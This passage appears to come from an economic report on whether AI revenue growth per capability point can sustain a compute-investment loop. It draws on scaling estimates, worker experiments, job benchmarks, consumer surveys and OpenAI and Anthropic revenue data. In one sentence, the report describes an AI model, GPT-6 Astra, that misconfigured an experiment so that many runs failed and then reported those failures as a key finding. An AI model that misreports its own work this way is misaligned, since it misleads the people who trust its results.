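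But a company with a flat budget might not get all of this progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. At the lower rate, the company would gain about 4 points a year. They also consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. Capability would then eventually stop rising if companies stopped enlarging their training runs, however good the algorithms became. In that case, more compute would be worth more than a loss curve suggests, because it would also allow companies to benefit from algorithms that were no use to them before.

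### What an ECI point has to earn

The self-limiting argument assumes that equal steps on the ECI bring roughly equal amounts of extra revenue, or at least less than a tenfold increase each. The index neither supports nor contradicts this assumption. Epoch AI warns that things people care about need not be linear in ECI units. For convenience, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score. On that scale, ten times more compute makes a model about three million times more capable, even though the models and data are the same.

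Arbitrary units drop out if revenue is compared directly with compute. Let S be the ECI score, C training compute and R revenue, and let b set how steeply revenue rises with the score:

S = 6.5 ln C + constant

R ∝ e^(bS) ∝ C^(6.5b)

Because the score rises with the logarithm of compute and revenue rises exponentially with the score, revenue grows as a power of compute, with exponent 6.5b. The loop fades if this exponent is below one, so we can't tell whether it fades just from the fact that each further ECI point takes more compute than the last. If a fixed share of revenue goes to training and prices stay constant, the quality channel sustains itself when b is about 0.154. At that value, revenue rises by about 17% per ECI point, or tenfold over 15 points.

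| Extra revenue per ECI point | Revenue after 15 more points | Loop gain from quality alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1× | 0.32 |
| 10% | 4.2× | 0.62 |
| 17% | 10× | 1 |
| 25% | 28× | 1.45 |

Opus 4.8 would have had to earn about 17% more than Opus 4.7 would have earned in the same market at the same time. The required increase is smaller if the company can also earn more by running more copies. At a demand elasticity of 2, selling more contributes 0.5 to the loop gain, so an increase of 8% per point is enough. At an elasticity of 5, 3% is enough. If chip prices rise as in the earlier example, quality alone has to raise revenue by 21% per point.

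The break-even also depends on the slope. If ten times more compute yields 9 points instead of 15, the break-even is about 30% per point. Cunningham and colleagues use the same slope, 6.5, to calculate the threshold for the research loop, a 15% rise in research productivity per point, so an error in the slope would affect both figures.

Altman's claim in *Three Observations* that the value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially" is stronger than this reply requires, since exponential growth at 17% per point would be enough. If growth were super-exponential, the percentage would rise with the score. A loop could start at 10% per point, with a gain of 0.62, and reach 25% per point, with a gain of 1.45, about 30 points later. Altman gave no figures for this relationship, and scaling measurements cannot supply them because they do not include prices or sales.

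### Small errors and long tasks

Steady gains in a score could plausibly bring much larger gains in usefulness, because many jobs are long chains of steps in which one mistake can spoil the whole chain. If a model makes an error on a fraction ε (epsilon) of steps, independently, it has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5%, and 690 at 99.9%. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score on a test of single steps by only 0.9 percentage points.

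METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, similarly measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of this horizon when the ECI came out. If that relationship holds, ten times more compute makes the horizon about eight times longer. To sustain the loop through quality alone, revenue would have to rise about 2.2-fold with each doubling of the horizon. If customers paid exactly in proportion to the horizon, the loop gain would be 0.9, slightly too low.

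The old loss curves imply that compute has a much smaller effect. If the error per step falls at the same rate as the removable loss, ten times more compute lengthens the tasks a model can complete by only about 43%. If customers paid in proportion to task length, the loop gain would then be 0.15. The two results differ so much partly because the link between the ECI and the time horizon comes from successive models, whose training methods also improved. Errors in real work are also not independent, and models can notice and correct some of them. The higher figure describes recent models better, but compute may not account for all of it.

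An ECI point can also be valued by the number of extra model copies it replaces. Using older estimates by Epoch AI, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that gaining one point is worth as much as running about 16–35% more copies. They warn that this figure combines two studies with different tasks and different generations of models. Because 20% more work does not necessarily bring in 20% more revenue, a gain that looks large enough to reach the break-even may fall short. If customers care only about the amount of work and industry-wide demand elasticity is near one, almost all of the revenue gain disappears.

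For the whole industry to get past 17% per point, better models probably have to do work that no number of copies of an older model could do. Long tasks are the obvious candidate. If a model almost always makes a fatal mistake halfway through a month-long project, a customer gains little from a hundred failed attempts. A model that finishes the project is a new product, and its price may have little to do with the old model's price.

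### Bounded and unbounded measures

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* examines how far conclusions about scaling depend on this choice of measure. It compares a leading developer that spends exponentially more on compute with a developer on a fixed budget, where both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The paper proves that the gap between them eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, but lasts on a measure without one unless that measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

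The ECI has no upper limit and rises with the logarithm of compute, so the gap between the two developers keeps widening. With the growth rates used above, the leading developer gains almost 18 points a year and the one with a fixed budget gains about 9. After three years they are 26 points further apart. But customers would see no difference on a task that both models can already do almost perfectly. Chess engines, for example, can keep improving for a very long time, even though a cheap phone can already beat the world champion.

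The paper compares two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks. The success rate cannot exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually be happy with a cheap model. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can do, and so benefits from every improvement. In METR's data, which the paper uses to illustrate both cases, the gap in time horizon keeps growing, while the gap in success rate on four-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks first widens and then shrinks.

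The revenue–compute loop weakens when models are already close to perfect at a task. Suppose a firm uses a model to sort insurance claims, and the model gets 90% of them right. A perfect model would sort only 11% more claims correctly, so if the firm pays per correct claim, revenue can grow by at most 11%, however much compute goes into the next model. The elasticity of revenue to compute falls towards zero, and customers switch to cheaper models.

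The paper points out that counting the "nines" of reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on) turns a bounded measure into an unbounded one. That doesn't by itself mean revenue will keep growing. For the insurer, going from 90% to 99% prevents 90 mistakes in every thousand claims, but going from 99% to 99.9% prevents only nine. An extra nine is worth more than the previous one only if it makes a new use possible, for example by letting the firm stop checking each claim.

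Revenue from any one task is therefore probably bounded, but total revenue can keep growing if new tasks become feasible. If old uses earn no more than before, then for revenue to rise tenfold with every 15 points, the new uses at each step must bring in nine times as much as all earlier uses combined. That is possible while AI revenue is small compared with the wages paid for the same kinds of work, but it gets harder as revenue grows.

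When developers compete for a contract that goes to the highest-scoring model, a tiny lead can win all of the revenue, even on a bounded measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* leaves such rewards out of its framework because they depend on several developers at once. These rewards give each company a strong reason to keep buying compute but, like other revenue won from rivals, do not raise the industry's loop gain.

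### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

The classic curves describe the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after this stage. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers' software rewards the successful attempts. Models can also use more inference compute to work through a problem at length before they answer. The rise of 14 ECI points a year began with the first models that reason in this way. Other models have gained only 6 points a year.

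Nobody outside the companies knows whether ten times more reinforcement learning also adds about 15 points. According to Cunningham and colleagues, scaling laws for reinforcement learning and figures for how much compute it uses remain largely unpublished. Some recent gains may have required unusually little extra compute. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a model's training compute. Increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase almost doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. A company could therefore make rapid progress for a while and then need about ten times more total compute for each further step. There was no sign of such a slowdown by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point.

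There is more public evidence about inference compute, and it mostly points to diminishing returns. If a model tries a problem many times and software can recognise a correct answer, the share of problems solved rises over a wide range of attempts and then levels off. In some board games, extra compute during play eventually stops improving a program's rating, although the rating has no upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* also cites an analysis by Ord that finds sharply diminishing returns to inference compute on METR's time horizon.

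Training and inference compute also affect a company's finances differently. A training run costs the same however many customers the model has, but if a model reasons ten times longer, every answer costs about ten times as much. The better answers leave more money for the next training run only if they raise revenue by more than they raise costs.

The 15-point estimate has a weakness: it relates scores to training compute only, while a reasoning model's score also depends on how long it thinks. Researchers do not yet have a scaling law that covers training and inference together. If the models with the most training compute also think the longest, the regression overstates the gain from training, because some of that gain comes from longer thinking, which the company has to pay for with every answer.

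## Controlled experiments: what a better model is worth to its users

For quality alone to sustain the revenue–compute loop, each extra ECI point has to raise revenue by about 17%. Experiments come closer than scaling measurements to showing whether it does. Researchers randomly assign different models to workers and measure how much faster or better they work. The results show what a better model is worth to its users, and so the most they would sensibly pay for it.

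### Translators, consultants and analysts

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators to translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator received one of 13 language models, or none, at random. Three experienced translators graded the results on a seven-point scale, and participants earned a bonus for high grades.

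Access to any model cut the average time per text from ten minutes to seven. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by 12.3%, raised grades by 0.25 points and increased earnings per minute, which depend on speed and quality, by 16.1%. Translators who had been slow without AI saved 21% of their time per tenfold increase, while fast ones saved 5%.

A second paper by Merali (2025), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used a similar design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and analysing the results of a trial. Access to any of the 13 models raised base earnings per minute by 81%. Base pay per task was fixed, so people worked about 1.8 times as fast. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about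 6%, which is half the effect found among translators.

Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, and Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms. This split is very uncertain, because the estimated effect of compute is too imprecise to rule out zero and the share for algorithms is what remains after subtracting compute's share.

On analysis and writing tasks, the study also compared the workers with models working alone. Ten times more compute raised the models' grades by half a point, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 without a model and about 4.3 with one, regardless of which model they used. People with a model improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. The translators, however, did better work with better models. So in at least some jobs, much of a strong model's value may be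 lost when a person edits its work.

Gains were also smaller on tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Time on these tasks fell by about 5% per year of model progress, which is not clearly different from zero, compared with 11% for analysis and writing. But the participants had only a chat window with few tools, so we can learn little from this result about the agents that companies sold in 2026.

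### From hours saved to the highest price

Suppose a firm pays an analyst $60 an hour, including overheads, for 100 hours a month of work like that in the later study. If a model makes the analyst 1.8 times as fast, the work takes 55 hours. The model saves 45 hours, worth $2,700, and a rational employer would pay up to that amount for it each month. This assumes the firm can either stop paying for those hours or fill them with equally valuable work.

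A model trained with ten times more compute saves another 6% of the remaining 55 hours. That is 3.3 hours, or about $200, so the highest price a user would pay rises by 7%. This works out to about 0.5% per point over 15 ECI points, while the translators' figures give about 1.6% per point. Both are far below 17%. Even a model that did all 100 hours of work instantly would be worth only $6,000, a little over twice as much as the current model. Faster help with the same short tasks therefore cannot sustain the loop.

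The firm could pay much less than $2,700. If a rival sells the older model for $50 a month, the firm has no reason to pay more than about $250 for the newer one, however much it values AI as a whole. The newer model's developer could still charge five times as much as the rival for a product worth 7% more, but only until the rival caught up.

### Tests of whole paid jobs

Value could grow much faster if models took over whole pieces of work instead of speeding up the people who do them. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examine three tests of paid work and give the best scores as of February 2026:

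| Test | Type of work | Average human time | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts rate the result as good as a professional's or better | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 2 hours | An AI grader finds that the result meets set requirements | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
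| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | Experts rate the result at least as good as the freelancer's | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Developers have released several stronger models since then, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now. The 4% may also have been too low at the time, because the models had to work without common programs such as Photoshop. Claude Opus 4.1 was already close to human performance on GDPval when OpenAI introduced the test in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

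Each GDPval task comes with all the information it requires, and the model never has to ask a client what they want or respond to feedback, so a high score doesn't mean a firm can replace the worker. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to make AI more useful as an assistant for isolated tasks than as a substitute for an employee.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models under more realistic conditions, on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would have, its own Google account, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result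 if an employee had submitted it.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these next-generation models also failed to meet the standard for employees, although they had the two highest ECI scores. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve quickly at narrow research benchmarks without improving as much at broader, economically valuable work. These results fit that possibility, but the standard is pass-or-fail, so a model could also improve a lot at such work and still fall below the pass mark.

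### Gradual gains or a sudden jump

A result that fails the standard can still save time if correcting it takes less time than starting again. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours at $60 an hour. Checking a model's draft takes two hours, and fixing it takes time in proportion to the requirements it fails to meet:

| Requirements met | Checking | Fixing | Hours saved | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
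| 20% | 2 hours | 8 hours | 0 | $0 |
| 65% | 2 hours | 3.5 hours | 4.5 | $270 |
| 100%, but the employer still checks | 2 hours | none | 8 | $480 |
| 100%, and the employer no longer checks | none | none | 10 | $600 |

Here the draft is worthless until it meets a fifth of the requirements. Its value then rises smoothly until the employer can stop checking it, when it jumps by a quarter. The jump would be larger for work that takes an expert a long time to check.

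Real drafts may be worth less than the table suggests, because the requirements that models miss can be the hardest ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An employee who missed the mistake would have published a false result. In Epoch AI's earlier test, *How close is AI to taking my job*, an article by Claude Opus 4.5 had so many problems that rewriting it from scratch seemed easier to the researcher. He put the chance that AI could write an acceptable article at 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by about the start of 2029.

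Once nobody has to check the work, a firm can also buy much more of it. If each task takes two hours to check, an employee who works 160 hours a month can check at most 80 tasks. Without checking, the firm can order as many as it can use. Demand then responds more strongly to lower prices, which strengthens the quantity channel as well as the quality channel.

There is a little evidence that models cross this threshold suddenly. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets the charts right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that on ORGWorld, a test that simulates nine-hour workdays, Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. Small differences in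 reliability could produce a gap like this. If a day took 20 steps and every step had to succeed, raising reliability from 92% to 98% per step would raise the share of completed days from 19% to 67%.

The total value of AI can rise smoothly even if every job has a threshold, because models reach different jobs' thresholds at different times. The loop still requires each ECI point to open up more valuable work than the last.

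Some heavy users of AI believe that the remaining gains are in a few demanding fields. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its cost for many tasks. Their test, GDPx, covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading, where they expect the strongest models to matter most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds it no better than the older Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for long or difficult tasks. These are judgements rather than measurements of value, but if they are right, revenue from better models will depend increasingly on specialised work that is expensive when people do it.

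### What consumers would accept to give up chatbots

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of AI to ordinary consumers by asking US users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a given payment. Each person saw one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500, and the researchers used the answers to estimate how many people would accept each amount.

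In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50 a month to give up AI, up from $98 in July 2025. The median was only about $11, so a minority of users accounts for most of the value. Across 115 million adult users, the consumer surplus, or the value users receive beyond what they pay, comes to $172 billion a year.

Nobody in these surveys had to give up a chatbot. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2018), by three of the same researchers, had compared the method with experiments that required participants to give up Facebook, but answers about AI could be less reliable. People also tend to demand more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so companies could not collect the whole $172 billion even if they had no rivals. But 12% of respondents refused even $500, and the estimate leaves out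 any value above that amount.

The capture share is revenue divided by total value, which is revenue plus consumer surplus. For revenue, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a forecast by the research company Gartner that puts the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at $14.2 billion in 2025. This gives a capture share of 11% with the July 2025 surplus and 8% with the March 2026 surplus. The true US share is lower, because the revenue is worldwide and the surplus covers only the United States. Earlier figures by Collis and Brynjolfsson, in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), were $97 billion of surplus and about $7 billion of US revenue in 2024, which gives 7%. These estimates may not apply to business customers.

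Competition is one likely reason the share is so low. The survey asked about losing every chatbot at once. Someone who would accept $124 for that might want almost nothing to give up ChatGPT alone, because Gemini and Claude would still be available. The average respondent used 2.6 AI products, and users of different chatbots didn't place significantly different values on AI.

Consumer value has also grown slowly compared with what the loop requires. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that the surplus reached $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The highest ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, so even if better models were the only reason new users joined, each point raised the surplus by only about 3%. All of the growth after March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly. That fall may be chance variation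 between surveys, but the surveys show no sign that ordinary users gained much from the models released that spring.

Revenue can grow much faster than value as long as the capture share is rising. If value grows by 58% a year and revenue triples each year, a capture share of 8% nearly doubles in the first year and would reach 100% after about four years. Revenue can also fall while value rises, if rivals cut their prices. And firms may take years to adopt a model that is already worth buying. In Merali's experiments, the workers received a model for free and practised with it before they began, but a real employer has to choose a model, pay for it and reorganise the work around it. A measured productivity gain may therefore bring in revenue much later, or the revenue may go to a competitor.

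## Market data: how revenue has followed model capability

Experiments can measure what a model is worth to its users, but what customers pay for it also depends on competition, the pace of adoption and their budgets. AI revenue has grown far faster than the experiments on short tasks would suggest, though growth slowed in the autumn of 2026.

### The revenue record

OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022. Its run rate reached $1.3 billion in mid-October 2023 and $1.6 billion about two months later, as Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*. For the years since then, You and Bye add OpenAI's run rate to Anthropic's. Later reports extend their series to the end of October 2026:

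| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Average monthly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | | | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion | 10% |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion | 14% |
| End of March 2026 | $25 billion | $30 billion | $55 billion | 22% |
| Early August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion | 18% |
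| End of October 2026 | $50 billion | $80 billion | $130 billion | 7% |

The figures in the last row are the least certain. The $80 billion for Anthropic is an estimate from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the market research firm Sacra. The OpenAI figure comes from anonymous sources. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, puts OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target.

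Some commentators distrusted Anthropic's run rates because the company was the only source for them. Willison (2026) replied that lying to investors about revenue would be securities fraud. Anthropic's stock-market filing later supported the figures. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year, compared with the $47 billion run rate the company announced in May (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI has published no accounts to check its figures against, and it declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. In October 2026, AI stocks fell on a report that OpenAI's run rate was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

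OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud platforms differently. OpenAI counts only the share it receives from the cloud company, while Anthropic counts everything the customer pays, as You and Bye point out.

This can distort the combined growth rate. Suppose a customer spends $100 on OpenAI's models through a cloud platform, and OpenAI receives $20 of it. If the customer moves that $100 to Anthropic, which counts all of it as revenue, the two companies' combined revenue rises by $80 even though spending on AI hasn't changed. Anthropic's share of the total has grown a lot since the start of 2025, so the table probably overstates growth somewhat.

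### Two jumps

You and Bye suggest that revenue jumps when models cross a threshold of usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and GPT-4 followed, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, then threefold in 2024. Better models were only part of the reason, because ChatGPT also let people use a model on a web page without writing software.

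The second jump came with coding agents. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew by an average of 20% a month in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, it grew by almost 50% a month, passing $30 billion in April, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Surpasses $30 Billion as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*. Growth then slowed to 21% a month through July and 7% a month from August to October, as You and Bye would expect if the jump was temporary.

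But coding agents were already earning substantial revenue before Opus 4.5. In September 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that Claude Code, the agent it had fully launched in May, was earning more than $500 million a year and that usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. By February 2026 Claude Code's run rate was above $2.5 billion, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls it the biggest catalyst of the company's growth. It still made up less than a fifth of Anthropic's total run rate, though that share excludes other companies' coding tools that run on Claude. Opus 4.5 therefore seems to have sped up a change that had already begun.

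OpenAI's growth sped up later. Its run rate rose by about 17% in the first two months of 2026 (Sen, 2026, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Skyrockets Beyond $25 Billion*) and by more than 20% in July alone (Benzinga, *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*). OpenAI's leaders credited the GPT-5.6 models, its coding agent Codex and an agent for businesses (Quartz, 2026). Each company's growth sped up when its own products improved, which suggests that quality mattered. If the cause had been businesses discovering coding agents in general, both companies would probably have sped up together. However, some of the new revenue may have come from the other company's customers.

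### Better models or wider use of old ones

If the growth came from wider use of existing models, those models should have kept earning more after newer ones appeared. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* provides a way to check this with weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The study treats each model version as a separate product because a version's abilities stay the same after release.

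Among leading model versions still on sale a year after launch, the median version earned 8% less than it had four weeks after launch. Over the same period, total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold. Almost all the growth therefore went to newer versions.

The newer versions may not have caused the growth. A firm that gives AI to another hundred employees will usually buy them the latest model, even if last year's would have been good enough. The purchase counts as revenue for the new model, but the firm might have spent just as much on the old one.

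The arrival of new customers, one kind of diffusion, looks less important in Anthropic's case. Sacra puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, so customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier. If the two figures cover the same period, those customers account for about three quarters of current revenue. They may be spending more because the models can do more, or because more of their employees have started using them.

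Disappointing models may also slow revenue growth. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models were weak compared with rivals' and users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonally low. Forlini reports that OpenAI's revenue was flat at least partly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received. That model came out only in November, so it can't explain why revenue had already failed to grow in October.

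If diffusion were the main cause of growth, a disappointing release would matter less, because customers could go on adopting the older models. But customers could also switch to a rival, so the two cases are better evidence that model quality affects each company's market share than that it affects total spending. Both model progress and diffusion have clearly contributed to growth, but nobody has measured how much each added.

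### Revenue per ECI point

The run rates above and Epoch AI's finding that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year give a rough estimate of how much extra revenue has accompanied each point. This estimate is simple arithmetic, not a published measurement. If revenue triples in a year, each point goes with about 8% more revenue, because 1.08 multiplied by itself 14 times is about 3. That is about half the break-even slope of 17%.

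| Yearly revenue growth | Period with about this pace | Revenue per point if capability caused all the growth | Loop gain | Revenue per point if capability caused half | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4× | August to October 2026 | 6% | 0.4 | 3% | 0.2 |
| 3× | 2024 | 8% | 0.5 | 4% | 0.3 |
| 4.7× | 2025 | 12% | 0.7 | 6% | 0.4 |
| 7.5× | January to August 2026 | 15% | 0.9 | 7% | 0.5 |

"Half" here refers to compound growth. If revenue triples and capability caused half of the growth, better models alone would have raised it 1.7-fold.

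Revenue would have to grow about ninefold a year to rise 17% for each point gained in model scores. Revenue growth in the first eight months of 2026 implies a figure close to 17%, but only if better models caused all of the growth. That estimate is also too high if scores rose faster in 2026 than their long-term trend. If they rose at 18 points a year, the estimate would be 12% per point.

These figures reflect both the quality channel and the quantity channel (revenue from running more copies), so adding a separate allowance for quantity would count that revenue twice. If ten times more compute adds 9 ECI points instead of 15, every loop gain in the table falls by 40%.

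Revenue growth per ECI point varies by company. From the start of 2025 to the end of October 2026, the highest ECI score rose by about 26 points on Epoch AI's trend. Anthropic's run rate grew 80-fold, or 19% per point, while OpenAI's grew ninefold, or 9% per point. The combined figure is 12%. Part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, which it can't do again, so its figure alone is weak evidence that the loop was already strong enough to accelerate.

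The relationship is also weak from month to month. Revenue growth slowed sharply in the autumn of 2026, while the ECI reached record scores. Customers may need a few months to respond to new models, but the companies may also be raising their scores by improving abilities that few customers will pay more for.

### Falling prices

The price of a given level of capability has dropped quickly. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, cites estimates that it falls tenfold or even 13-fold a year. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3 cost $60 in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds a slower fall of about 70% a year. It compares the prices of all paid models in its sample, giving more weight to heavily used ones and adjusting for differences in capability, speed and other features.

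Developers rarely cut the prices of models already on sale. The study finds that list prices change in only 3.5% of the weeks in which a version is available, and that price changes for popular versions are increases as often as cuts. Instead, new models offer more capability for the money. The average price customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, so they seem to have used most of the improvement to buy better models rather than to save money. This helps the loop because customers who always move to the latest model keep paying for improvements.

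Customers who are satisfied with last year's abilities pay ever lower prices for them. If the price of an existing use falls tenfold and the elasticity of demand is 1.1, revenue from that use rises by about a quarter. That elasticity is close to the short-run estimates by Demirer and colleagues. At an elasticity of 0.7, revenue halves. Neither result is close to a tripling of revenue, so most growth has to come from better models, new uses or new users.

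Price competition intensified in the summer of 2026. Prices for leading US models fell by almost a quarter in about a month as cheaper Chinese models drew customers away, Benzinga reports. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the lower prices and discounts cost the company about a tenth of what the extra usage would have earned at the old prices.

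Demand elasticity is hard to measure because prices seldom change for reasons unrelated to demand. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* tried to use the release of two cheap models by the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 as a natural experiment. But rivals hardly changed their prices in response, and the same method gave similar results for all the other eight-week periods. The study's estimate of 0.7 therefore comes mainly from comparing expensive models with cheap ones. The estimate based only on price changes within a single version is about 0.4, with a wide margin of error. The true response could be much larger if customers take time to switch.

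The evidence on capability is stronger. On the study's scale, a one-standard-deviation improvement in capability multiplies a model's share of programming use by about 20, but its share of trivia questions by less than two. Programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter can classify. Across all uses, capability had less effect on a model's share after May 2025, when customers were concentrating on a few similar leading models. If leading models stay this similar, a small improvement will bring a developer less extra revenue than it once did.

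### The short earning life of a model

A trained model loses revenue as customers leave it for better ones. In the same study, the median leading version loses half of its share of OpenRouter revenue within 12 weeks of its first month on sale, and about 96% within a year. Its share of use halves in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play, but doesn't decline during the first year in translation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. Four weeks after its successor came out, its share had shrunk by three quarters.

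How much a model earns before customers leave depends heavily on market growth. A version that starts out earning $100 million a month and loses 7% of its market share each week would earn roughly $300 million in its first year if the market stayed the same size, and roughly $700 million if the market grew twelvefold over that year. An industry-wide slowdown would therefore make it harder for a company to recover the cost of each training run, even if it kept its place among its rivals.

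The study estimates that only a seventh to a quarter of developers' investment in model versions increases the total value of the versions they have on sale, while the rest replaces lost value. Developers' ability to build good models loses value more slowly, at about 40–50% a year, because they can use what they learned from one model in the next.

These rates probably don't apply to the whole market. OpenRouter's customers switch easily, and they don't include large firms with negotiated contracts, which are likely to change models more slowly. The AI companies' own apps may switch even faster than OpenRouter's customers, since they usually move everyone to a new model as soon as it comes out. OpenRouter's revenue has also grown faster than the largest AI companies' revenue. If it had grown at their pace, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67–78% over the year instead of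 8%.

### Cheaper rivals and the capture share

Sacra reports that many firms use models from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them after each major release. According to Quartz, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said in July 2026 that customers who had relied heavily on Claude Code started looking for an alternative after receiving a very high bill. When customers can switch, a developer can charge only for its model's advantage over the next best choice, not for the model's full value.

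Open-weight models make that choice cheaper. Anyone can download and run them, so many cloud companies can compete to offer the same model. Nicolas cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, which only their developers control. Open models' share of paid tokens on OpenRouter rose from 32% in January 2026 to 70% in October.

Nicolas nevertheless argues that the leading companies can keep charging more because they release new models before open ones catch up. In October, closed models received 72% of spending and cost an average of $0.52 per million tokens. That was 6.2 times the price of open models, up from 4.3 times in January. By Nicolas's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together receive 86% of corporate AI spending, up from 67% a year earlier.

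The same data are less reassuring on spending than on the price gap. The January prices and token shares imply that closed models received about 90% of OpenRouter spending in January, so their share fell by about 18 percentage points in nine months. The price gap may also have grown partly because customers with easy tasks moved to open models, leaving closed models with the customers who needed the most expensive versions.

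Cheap rivals therefore seem to reduce the capture share most for abilities that are no longer new. They can also weaken the loop by limiting how long a company can charge a premium for each advance. But they may give a company more reason to keep training, since only a better model restores the premium. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) reports that both leading US companies have also responded by releasing cheaper models.

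### Compute shortages and reverse causation

Revenue, compute and capability have all grown together, so it is hard to tell which caused which. More compute, for example, can raise revenue through the quantity channel even if the model stays the same. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a change from spare compute to a shortage. Anthropic paid high prices for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026.

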